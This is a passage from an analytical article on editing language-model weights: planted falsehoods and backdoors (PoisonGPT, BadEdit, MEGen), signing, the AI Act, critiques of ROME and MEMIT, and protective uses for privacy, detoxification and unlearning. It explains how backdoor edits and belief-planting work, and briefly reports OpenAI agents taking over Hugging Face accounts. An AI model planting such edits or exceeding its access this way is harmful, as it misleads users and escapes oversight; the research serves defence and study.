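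Outside research, there is no known confirmed case of anyone planting a falsehood or hidden behaviour in a published model by editing its weights. PoisonGPT was a staged demonstration. In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) write that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses in how people share models, but their example of a malicious replacement is malware. Chen and colleagues expect that someone has potentially used editing to harm open models, but they name no instance.

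The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that the attack is rare. Youssef and colleagues point out that a wrong answer about history looks like an ordinary error, whereas a stolen password eventually leads to a complaint. But an attacker who wants money has little reason to plant a false fact and wait for the right person to ask about it, because malware pays immediately and works on whoever runs it.

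Attackers do have opportunities to replace weights under a genuine name. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts, according to researchers cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. A larger intrusion in July reached part of Hugging Face's production systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models.

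### What a signature proves

Signing is the main defence against that kind of silent replacement. The publisher's software computes a hash of each model file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

Tools for verifying published weights arrived shortly after the position paper. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software in April 2025 that can sign a model of any size or format. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March of that year, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, said Google was still prototyping signing for its model hub, Kaggle. Some published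 weights can therefore now be verified, through a voluntary system that at least one large publisher uses.

A valid signature shows that a particular key holder or account signed the files, but not that the files were free of malicious edits when they were signed. If an employee edits the weights before signing them, the signature is still valid. Google (2025) says users can trust a signed model, assuming nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained it.

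A signature alone would not have stopped PoisonGPT. Its creators could have signed the model themselves, and the check would have passed for anyone who accepted "EleuterAI" as the publisher. It would have failed only for users who specified EleutherAI's own identity. The command-line tool described in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the user to state which identity to expect, so it would not protect someone who copied the misspelt name from the fraudulent page.

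Fine-tuned copies are even harder to verify, because legitimate fine-tuning changes the files just as an attack does, so the original publisher's signature no longer applies. Hugging Face lets uploaders declare which base model a copy came from, but the declaration isn't evidence of how the model was changed. Youssef and colleagues propose a voluntary badge for publishers who disclose their edits. The badge would reward honest publishers, but it wouldn't expose those who hide their edits.

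The news-summary scenario calls for proof that a stated dataset and training program produced these exact weights. Repeating the training is a poor way to get that proof. Huynh and Hardouin point out that randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that retraining a large model would often be too expensive anyway. They proposed instead a cryptographic certificate, made using secure hardware, that ties a model to its data and code. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also discusses going beyond signed files to tamper-proof records about models. Even with a complete record, someone would still have to judge whether the listed data and code were harmless.

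### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Youssef and colleagues single out the EU's AI Act as the law that addresses malicious alteration. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must cover model poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. A bank that builds its credit-scoring system on a model with a planted backdoor is close to the case described in Article 15(5).

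The obligation doesn't yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk duties as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The obligation applies to high-risk systems and so falls on the companies that provide them. It doesn't require a hub to examine every model it hosts, and it wouldn't normally cover a general chatbot that gives false information about the moon landing.

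## The case that editing is too shallow and too damaging to add much risk

Youssef and colleagues considered three objections to their own argument, one of which is that editing ruins the model. Some single ROME edits have made a model collapse, so that it predicts ordinary text very badly. Long series of ROME or MEMIT edits have made models lose earlier edits and eventually most of their abilities. Youssef and colleagues reply that small changes to ROME's code prevent collapse after single edits, and that other families of methods seem free of the problem so far.

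Another objection is that few people use openly published models. Most use ChatGPT, Claude or some other model that its developer hosts, so a doctored download never reaches them. Youssef and colleagues reply that journalists and others do run open models, and that an employee could alter a hosted one. This shows that some people are exposed, but the objection is about how many, and they give no figures.

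The last objection is that editing introduces no new risk. Unedited models already show bias, repeat misinformation and may contain backdoors, so careful users should be on guard anyway. Youssef and colleagues answer that an edit is more targeted. Many methods for detecting bias and misinformation look for patterns across a model's answers, and an edited model may not show any. That is plausible for a single false fact but less so for bias, because Chen and colleagues' one-sentence edits raised bias scores for several groups at once.

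The objection is harder to answer if editing is compared with fine-tuning, which did better than ROME on some models in Chen and colleagues' tests.

Other researchers doubt, on technical grounds, that an edit changes what a model knows. They mostly criticise editing as a way to update knowledge, and don't claim that it can't be misused.

### Finding a fact and changing it

ROME rests on the assumption that the best layer to edit is the one where the model stores the fact. Meng and colleagues had compared causal tracing results with editing success only on average across many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared them fact by fact.

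They took 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one, restoring five neighbouring feed-forward layers at a time. Their tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the restoration recovers, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. They then used ROME to write a false answer for each fact, trying nine different layers, and scored each edit as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

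where p is the probability of the false answer. A score of 1 means that the edit raised this probability as far as it could go.

Contrary to the assumption, edits were not more successful where tracing effects were larger. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. Edits to layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT normally edit, worked even though tracing placed many of the facts outside those layers.

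Part of the result may be a ceiling effect. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same result with other measures of success, including scores for rephrasings and for neighbouring facts, and with MEMIT and fine-tuning. They also tried editing tasks that resembled tracing more closely. The link was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject's name, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in success. All of these results come from short English prompts and models of at most 6 billion weights.

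Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact while it processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where a change can override that information. They still credit tracing with showing the importance of the subject's last token. Their tentative explanation for the difference is that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to do so. If so, an edit can override the old fact without erasing it, which matters for attempts to undo edits.

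The finding weakens the theory behind ROME but doesn't make the method less useful to an attacker, who can skip the search for the fact and edit a default layer. But a defender who traces a suspicious fact can't assume that any tampering is in the layer that tracing points to.

### What a correct edit would be

To test an edit, researchers need to specify how the model should behave afterwards. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody can say what that behaviour should be. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should take in information that conflicts with its beliefs. Philosophers have no agreed solution, and the paper lists twelve open problems for editing.

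Several of these problems concern what should follow from an edit. If an edit tells a model that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both men could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so a tester can't say what the model should now answer about Obama's nationality. With stranger edits, the consequences are even harder to work out. If an edit says the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether the model should conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. The right conclusion also depends on what else the model takes to be true, which editing tests don't check.

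An edit also has no source, evidence or surrounding conversation, so "The Space Needle is in London" looks the same whether it comes from the model's owner or a saboteur. Hase and colleagues point out that developers want models to accept corrections but resist falsehoods from untrustworthy people, and that editing tests don't distinguish between these cases.

It's also unclear whether a language model has beliefs of its own to revise. It learned from text by many writers who disagreed, and it may be imitating whichever writer the prompt suggests. If so, an edit might change the answers of one imitated writer and leave the others alone, which could explain why edits often fail to carry over to new contexts. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a model to revise beliefs, so there is little reason to expect it to do so after a few steps of further training on one sentence.

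To measure the problem where a correct answer does exist, the researchers built a small artificial world. They generated 204 million tokens of simple statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. Where a person studied, for instance, affected what job that person was likely to have. They trained an 83-million-weight transformer on the statements and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data, to calculate what a rational agent would conclude after each edit. For a person's job, the calculation is

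P(job) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school),

summed over the possible schools. Suppose 70% of an architecture school's graduates become architects, compared with 10% of a drama school's. If an edit makes it 95% certain that Arthur Green attended the architecture school and leaves 5% for the drama school, the probability that he is an architect should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

The edited transformer always gave the new answer to the edited statement. When the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the model answered correctly 1% of the time. For example, changing a woman's university should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model's answer did not reflect this.

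Hase and colleagues got these numbers by editing a tiny model with a rank-one form of LoRA, not with ROME. The model had never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, and they acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They also consider editing necessary, because people need some way to control what models treat as true. By their account, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) were harsher and argued against treating language models as editable stores of knowledge at all.

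They also complain that nearly all existing tests measure how well a method turns a true answer into a false one, which earlier work by Hase and others had found easier than correcting a model's mistakes. The published success rates may therefore overstate how well editing corrects mistakes while being about right for sabotage.

### Tests that gave away part of the answer

Even for the edited fact itself, the near-perfect scores in the literature depend on how researchers ran the test. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined a common practice called teacher forcing. If the question is "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" and the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the tester feeds the model "Wilhelm", whatever it produced first, and checks whether "Conrad" comes next. A model that begins with the wrong name is corrected at every step, whereas a real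 user would see the error and everything that followed from it.

Testers also cut the output off at the length of the correct answer, so they never saw what came next. Some edited models repeated the name over and over. Others continued with something irrelevant or contradicted themselves. One answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 ordinary quiz questions, and edited a model to give the right answers to questions it had got wrong. To test the edits, they added task instructions to each question, let the model write until it stopped, and had another language model judge its answer. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the average success rate over six methods was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual kind of test.

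That average combines methods that hold up reasonably well with others that fail almost completely. The table shows success rates in per cent for single edits to Llama-3-8b.

| Method | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, realistic test | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 91.6 | 100.0 | 56.0 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 69.1 |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 88.2 | 96.7 | 64.9 |
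| GRACE | 100.0 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 1.8 |
| WISE | 80.7 | 21.2 | 91.0 | 12.1 |

GRACE and WISE, the two memory-based methods, did worst, mainly because the model added errors after giving the right answer. ROME still planted 84% to 88% of the CounterFact falsehoods on the three models tested, but its success fell to between 42% and 49% when the questions were rephrased.

A controlled experiment on 3,000 QAEdit questions shows which parts of the usual test inflated ROME's score, which started at 98.5%. Adding task instructions lowered it to 93.0%, removing teacher forcing to 85.1%, and using a model as judge to 78.3%. The largest fall, to 55.6%, came from letting the model generate text until it stopped on its own. So in many of the failures, the model gave the intended answer and then spoiled it by generating more text. An attacker might still count these outputs as successes, unless the model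 repeated the falsehood so many times that the reader became suspicious.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. Average success across the methods fell to about 9%, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% at most. The experiment used a repaired version of ROME, with the same kind of repair that Youssef and colleagues cite in reply to the objection that editing ruins models. The repair evidently doesn't protect a model from a thousand edits. Other families of methods also seem unlikely to escape the problem, since MEND scored zero. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no method reached 30% in the batch experiments with 1,000 edits.

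### Questions with "not" in them

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspect that an edit works like an adversarial attack. In such an attack, a tiny change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer. The change exploits a shortcut in the network and has nothing to do with what the input means. Editing also looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output, so it may find shortcuts too. An edit meant to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux might only link "Darrieux" with "English", whatever words come between them.

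Liu and colleagues tested this by adding "not" to the edit, to the question, or to both. They applied nine locate-and-edit methods to two models, on four datasets, with 2,000 edits each. The results below, for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, show the percentage of cases in which the model produced the edit's target word ("English" in the example).

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
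|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

A model that had learned that someone's mother tongue is English would rarely complete "Her mother tongue is not" with "English", but on three datasets the edited model usually did. The last column shows that editing a denial into the weights often made the model assert what the edit denied, which should worry anyone who edits for good reasons.

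Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama model seldom answered a negated question with the target word after an ordinary edit, with any of the methods. They describe such errors as more common on that dataset, but their table shows the opposite. The main tables also don't show how the models complete negated sentences about facts from ordinary training, so part of the failure could be a general weakness with "not". And 2,000 edits is a lot for one model, so a single edit might behave better.

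Their second test avoids negation by asking the model whether a statement such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT produced the planted word in 93.4% of Multi-CounterFact cases, but the model judged the planted statement true in only 37.3%. On MQuAKE the two figures were 69.9% and 14.9%. The true-or-false score was lower than the rate of producing the planted word in 32 of the 36 combinations of method and dataset. Guessing would give about 50%, so scores as low as 15% suggest that the model often rejected the statement that the edit had taught it to complete.

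### A changed answer and a changed belief

We can use a model's behaviour to distinguish a changed answer from a changed belief without settling whether language models really believe anything. An edit has changed an answer if the model gives the new one when asked. It has changed a belief, in the sense used here, if the model also relies on the new claim in related tasks and keeps to it when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured both behaviours, along with whether the network represents the claim internally as it does ordinary truths.

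The researchers planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a much larger model than those in most editing research. Some claims described events after the model's training data ended, and some gave false accounts of earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a new tour. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

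The researchers compared three ways of planting each claim. They wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best one. They edited the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a locate-and-edit method. They also used synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on text that another model has written as if the claim were true. This took 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

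To see how far a claim spread, the researchers set tasks that depended on it indirectly. After planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, they asked the model for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both affected the answers, while AlphaEdit mostly didn't and often planted only one part of the story.

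The other two methods, prompting and document training, differed in how well the planted claims held up when challenged. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage repeating the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. The model often abandoned claims planted by prompt but mostly kept those from document training, and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent of them. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before answering, extra reasoning made almost no difference.

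The exceptions were mostly claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. So even this method can change a model's answers without fully changing the underlying belief.

For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones by the model's hidden states. These classed most of the claims planted by prompt or document training as true. They then trained other probes specifically to find planted falsehoods, this time in an 8-billion-weight model. The new probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the document-trained claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Catching a claim doesn't prove that the model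 disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up on words expressing surprise, which were more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web text.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which writes short facts about a subject, because the claims were stories several paragraphs long that the researchers had to break into single-sentence edits. But the result agrees with those of Hase, Liu and their colleagues, who used simple facts and also found that edits changed the answer to the edited prompt but changed little of what should have followed from the new answer.

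### How deep an attack has to go

A model's maintainer needs thousands of edits to work together, hold up under rewording and stay consistent with the model's other answers, while an attacker may need only one wrong answer to one question. If a reader asks whether vaccines contain microchips and the edited model answers yes, the harm doesn't depend on its answers about vaccine factories. An attacker can also choose the claim, test it and discard any edit that fails, so an average success rate of 60% or 70% is a smaller obstacle than for a maintainer.

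Backdoors need even less depth. In Youssef and colleagues' example, the bank's model has to approve a loan when the trigger appears, but it doesn't have to treat the applicant as creditworthy in any other context.

The shallowness of edits limits some attacks. A user who rewords the question, asks whether a claim is true, or argues with the answer has a fair chance of getting the original fact back. A ROME-style edit is also unlikely to work for attacks that rely on the model to act on a falsehood, for instance by writing software around a wrong safety limit, or for propaganda that requires many connected claims to support one another.

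An attacker who wanted that kind of depth could train on synthetic documents instead, since write access allows both. The technical criticisms therefore weaken the claim that editing tools are especially dangerous more than the claim that altered weights are dangerous in general. Editing still requires less data and time. The deeper method took 80,000 documents and a training run for each claim, while ROME needs one sentence and, on a small model, a few seconds.

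## The case that editing can make models safer

A model's owner can change its weights just as an attacker can, and sometimes has an urgent reason to do so. If a model repeats a private person's phone number, the owner can edit the model using only the offending text. The alternative, deleting the number from the training data and retraining the model, is too expensive to repeat for every complaint. The owner also knows which weights the edit changed and can run the same tests before and after it.

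Some researchers use editing to remove personal data, make models refuse harmful requests, and remove chosen knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. Owners can also use an edit as a hidden mark that identifies their model. But protecting a model is harder than sabotaging it, because a defender who wants to keep a phone number private, for example, has to block every prompt that would reveal it.

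### Personal data

Language models memorise some of their training text word for word, including contact details. Venditti and colleagues introduced Private Association Editing in 2024 to break the link between a person's name and their details. A single edit can cover several people. Venditti and three of those colleagues later concluded that models mostly memorise the text around an email address, without connecting the address to its owner. *Private Memorization Editing* (Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits the memorised passages themselves.

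Their method, PME, starts with a passage from the training data that makes the model produce a real address. It uses gradient descent to find a final hidden state that would produce a dummy such as "mail@domain.com" instead, and then spreads the change across the network. Because Hase and colleagues had found that tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it, PME changes every layer. Let x_l be the sum of the feed-forward outputs up to layer l, and x_L the final hidden state. The layer's weight is

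w_l = (x_l · x_L) / ‖x_L‖²,

which measures how far the sum already points towards the final state. PME divides each weight by the total to get the layer's share. A layer with a 5% share gets 5% of the new final state as its target output, and PME writes that target with MEMIT's least-squares update.

The researchers tested PME on GPT-J and two smaller GPT-Neo models. All three were trained on the Pile, an open collection of text, so the researchers could check every leak against the training data. They tested 3,333 email addresses, 4,503 phone numbers and 4,550 web addresses, which can contain login details. The stronger of two attacks prompted the model with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that preceded the item in the training data. The weaker one used only the owner's name and a request for the item. The edits used only the 200-token prompts, so the other prompts tested whether the protection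 carried over.

The table shows how many items GPT-J leaked. DeMem is an unlearning method that uses reinforcement learning.

| Method | Emails, 50-token prompt | Emails, 200-token prompt | Web addresses, 50-token prompt | Web addresses, 200-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 353 | 537 | 112 | 168 |
| PME | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| MEMIT | 1 | 0 | 39 | 16 |
| GRACE | 313 | 7 | 112 | 2 |
| DeMem | 25 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

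GRACE blocked nearly every leak on the prompts used for editing, but most of the addresses leaked again when those prompts were shortened, so testing with shorter prompts matters. PME did much better, though the smallest model still leaked 16 of 75 web addresses on the 200-token prompts.

When Ruzzetti and colleagues edited GPT-J to address all the leaked items at once, leaks over the three prompt lengths fell from 2,179 to 5, while MEMIT reduced them to 20. (Their summary table gives 2,655 as the starting figure, but the detailed counts add up to 2,179.) Leaks from name-only prompts fell from 114 to zero. Accuracy on three standard tests stayed the same, but the model became slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage.

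This study did test its method against an attacker trying to extract the data, but a fairly limited one. The attacker sent each prompt once, took the model's most likely continuation, and saw only the text. Ruzzetti and colleagues leave repeated queries and other ways of sampling to later work, and they didn't check whether the addresses remained in the hidden states. The method also requires the original training text, and it can't remove secrets that lack a fixed form, such as something a person revealed over a conversation.

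*PATCH* (2025) continues in this direction by editing circuits, the connected parts of a network that together produce a leak of private information. It claims a better balance between privacy and usefulness than existing defences.

### Harmful answers

People can often get around a model's safety training by putting a harmful request inside a role-play or another attack prompt. ROME and MEMIT are poorly suited to fixing this because they need a subject to edit, and harmful requests often have no clear subject. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DINM, a method that searches for a layer to edit instead.

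DINM needs one attack prompt with a safe and an unsafe response. It runs both responses through the model and picks the layer where their hidden states are furthest apart:

ℓ = argmax ‖h_safe − h_unsafe‖.

DINM then trains the second feed-forward matrix of that layer for a few steps to make the safe response more likely. A penalty keeps the model's answer to an ordinary question close to the original. DINM also adds a sentence to every user's prompt, asking the model to answer if the request is reasonable.

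To test DINM, the researchers built SafeEdit, a benchmark that combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts. After each edit, they tested the model on the harmful question alone, then with a new question, with a new attack prompt, and with a new question and a new attack prompt together. A classifier with about 97% accuracy labelled each response safe or unsafe. The average share of safe responses across these four tests rose from 43.5% to 86.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 47.3% to 96.8% on Mistral-7B-v0.1.

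On a separate test set, DINM also beat direct preference optimization (DPO), which had far more training data, by 92.2% to 84.2% on Llama and 97.1% to 93.7% on Mistral. The side effects differed more, with Mistral's accuracy on trivia questions falling from 51.2% to 42.9% after DINM and to 6.1% after DPO. This is good evidence that one small edit can do less damage than a badly judged training run, although a better run might have avoided most of it.

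The added sentence accounts for part of the improvement. On Llama, with the original attack prompts included in the average, about 44% of the unedited model's responses were safe. This rose to 65% with the sentence alone, 82% with the edit alone and 89% with both.

Wang and colleagues also argue that preference training only trains the model to bypass its harmful weights, while DINM begins to erase them. But their measure of toxicity in the edited region fell by only 2.72%, and they call the explanation hypothetical. They did not test whether the harmful behaviour could be restored. All their attack prompts came from a fixed collection, and none were written specifically to defeat the edited model.

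Two later studies found that many of the safe responses came from models that no longer worked properly. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to harmless instructions before and after editing, which the original benchmark had not done. On a scale where 100 means the same answer, DINM scored 66.2 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, 13.6 on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 3.9 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Trivia accuracy on Llama 3 fell by less than two points, so a trivia test would have missed the problem. DINM had altered one matrix in one layer, which shows that changing a small part of the weights can affect almost everything the model writes.

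Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that some edited models answered attack prompts with "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier accepts because it contains nothing harmful. With fairly strong edits, the editing method DINM removed nearly all unsafe responses from six models, but three of them produced almost nothing except repetition. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable repetition.

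Further edits often made things worse. Dong and colleagues corrected ten unsafe behaviours one after another, and the number of failures fell steadily on only one model, Llama-2-7B. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. Edits made in English also carried over poorly to eight other languages, with Qwen2-7B the main exception. On most models, a user might therefore get past the edit by translating the request. These experiments used at most 100 test items, but the failures were too large for the small sample to explain.

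Lu and colleagues' method, ToxEdit, addresses the damage to harmless answers by keeping the original matrix and editing a copy. A classifier checks the model's hidden state and sends a request through the copy only if it looks harmful. This raised the score for harmless instructions to between 94.6 and 98.0 on the three models, and about 98% of responses to new attacks were safe. Without the classifier, the score for harmless instructions on Llama 3 dropped to 6.7.

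The classifier is therefore the main protection for ordinary use. It also creates a new weak point, because any harmful request it misses goes to the original weights. Someone who has downloaded the model could also remove the classifier.

### Unlearning

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask for their data to be deleted, which is one reason researchers study unlearning. Unlearning has a slightly different aim from editing. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an edit has a chosen new answer, while unlearning removes information without necessarily replacing it.

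*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as a case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal such as "I don't know". It compares five editing methods with four unlearning methods. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted answers less likely. Gradient difference does the same while also training on examples the model should keep.

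The researchers used two sets of questions, one about world facts from the models' original training and one about invented contracts that they had just taught the models. They measured how much of the true answer's wording appeared in the output, from 0 to 1, and combined the results as

score = 1 − overlap on forgotten questions + overlap on retained questions.

A perfect score is 2. A model that has forgotten either everything or nothing scores 1. The table gives the scores calculated from their results.

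| Method | Facts, Llama-2-7B | Facts, Mistral-7B | Contracts, Llama-2-7B | Contracts, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| Gradient difference | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Preference optimization | 1.09 | 1.40 | 1.68 | 1.06 |
| ROME | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| WISE | 1.48 | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.61 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.07 |

The editing methods WISE and AlphaEdit are serious competitors to unlearning methods, but not clearly better. Li and colleagues conclude that both outperform all the unlearning methods on facts from original training, which is true for Llama, but gradient difference did better than both on Mistral. An unlearning method also did best on both contract tests. The comparison is a little unfair to the editing methods, though, because they didn't use the examples of what to keep.

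ROME did badly because it had to make dozens of edits in succession. Unlearning can need fewer edits, since many questions can share one refusal. When the researchers merged questions in groups of five and made one edit per group, ROME's score on 80 facts rose to 1.62, slightly above the 1.60 for gradient difference.

The researchers attacked the models by having GPT-4 reword the questions. Rewording raised the overlap between the model's answers and the true answers only from 0.08 to 0.14 after AlphaEdit, but from 0.28 to 0.46 after WISE. Rewording is a mild test, and a model that refuses to answer may still contain the information. The researchers also measured the probability that each model gave to the true answers. It was 0.35 after AlphaEdit, the same as after GRACE, which had hardly changed the model's answers. AlphaEdit may therefore have hidden the facts without removing them, but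 the measure is hard to interpret because a model that gradient ascent had ruined scored 0.59.

Invented facts allow a stricter comparison, because researchers can train a reference model that never saw them. Hossain and Kagal (2025), in *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to make Llama-2-7B forget a tenth of the questions in TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors. They counted a method as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model's answers from the reference model's (p > 0.05). They also gave each model a utility score for everything it should have kept, and the reference model scored 0.61.

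Only two combinations passed. ROME, with the word "dummy" as the new answer to every question, reached a p-value of 0.12, but utility fell to 0.15. IKE, with wrong answers in the prompt, reached 0.25 and kept utility at 0.47, but it doesn't change the weights, so the facts are still in the model. WISE kept nearly all its utility and forgot almost nothing, because the version used here didn't apply its edits when the model generated text, which may explain part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results. None of the four unlearning methods passed, so editing did better, though with drawbacks that few model owners would accept.

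Researchers had widely adopted editing methods as baselines for unlearning by July 2026, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). A baseline is a method that new ones are meant to outperform, so this wide use is little evidence about whether anyone should rely on editing to delete personal data.

### Conditions for protective editing

Editing can make models safer only if its side effects stay small in ordinary use. The results for DINM show that model owners can't establish this with trivia questions and a safety classifier. They need to compare full answers to harmless requests before and after editing, read some of the answers the classifier labelled safe, and repeat these checks as edits accumulate.

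The removal must also withstand attempts to recover the content, and the evidence that it does is weaker. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that unlearning methods struggle even when the adversary only asks plain questions in different formats. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) reports that attackers can recover suppressed knowledge after both editing and unlearning, and notes that editing often removes personal data incompletely.

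Whether an edit has to remove information or only block the answer depends on who has the weights. If a company hosts the model and users can only type into it, an edit that reliably blocks the answer may be enough, even if the information is still in the model. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can inspect the hidden states, remove a classifier or train the model further, so the edit has to remove the information itself. None of the three main studies tested its edits against an attacker with access to the weights.

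## Is inserting a backdoor the same operation as correcting a fact?

Within a single layer of the network, inserting a backdoor is the same operation as correcting a fact. A correction requires a new weight matrix W' such that W'k = v, where k is the subject's key and v is the layer output that leads to the correct answer. W' should also change the output for other keys as little as possible. A backdoor has the same requirements, except that k is the trigger's key and v leads to the attacker's answer. ROME uses the same equation whether k represents the Space Needle or a meaningless string.

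Published backdoor methods use the mathematics of fact editing almost unchanged. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, look for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K − V‖ + ‖(W + Δ)K_b − V_b‖.

K and V contain the layer's ordinary keys and values, while K_b and V_b contain the trigger's keys and the values the attacker wants. MEMIT minimises the same two errors, in squared form, when it writes a batch of facts. In *MEGen*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) plant a backdoor with MEMIT's update formula. You therefore can't tell from the form of such an update whether it was meant to correct a fact or plant a backdoor.

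### What a trigger has to do

A backdoor edit has to work in a wider range of contexts than a factual correction. A fact belongs to one subject, which ROME can represent with one averaged key, but a trigger has to work in any text. In the bank example, the loan applications may have nothing in common except the trigger. The hidden state at the trigger depends on the words before it, so the trigger's key changes from one application to the next.

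The earlier two-dimensional ROME example shows the difficulty. The edit raised the first output for the key (1, 1) from 1 to 3. Suppose a trigger has this key in one sentence but the key (1, 0.5) in another. For the second key, the edit raises the first output from 1 to only 1.4 + 0.8 = 2.2, which is 60% of the intended increase. If the trigger's key in a third sentence is (1, −0.5), the first output falls from 1 to 0.6, so the edit makes the attacker's answer less likely.

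For this reason, BadEdit represents one trigger by many keys taken from different contexts. A batch of 15 keys produces an update that is the sum of up to 15 column-times-row products, whereas ROME's update is a single product. In GPT-2 XL, 15 products still leave most directions unchanged, but each additional product is another way the edit can disturb how the model processes ordinary text.

Specificity is also harder to achieve with a backdoor, because the model must change its response to a text with the trigger but treat the same text without it exactly as before. BadEdit's update includes a second part, computed from clean examples, to protect the ordinary answers. The generalization requirement is partly reversed too. A corrected fact should hold however the question is worded, but a backdoor should ignore strings that merely resemble the trigger, or ordinary users will set it off by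 accident.

A behaviour is also harder to specify than an answer. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, the editor looks for a value that makes "Paris" likely. The output "Approve the loan" is nearly as simple to specify, but no single word stands for "favour one company whenever somebody asks for advice".

### BadEdit compared with ordinary training

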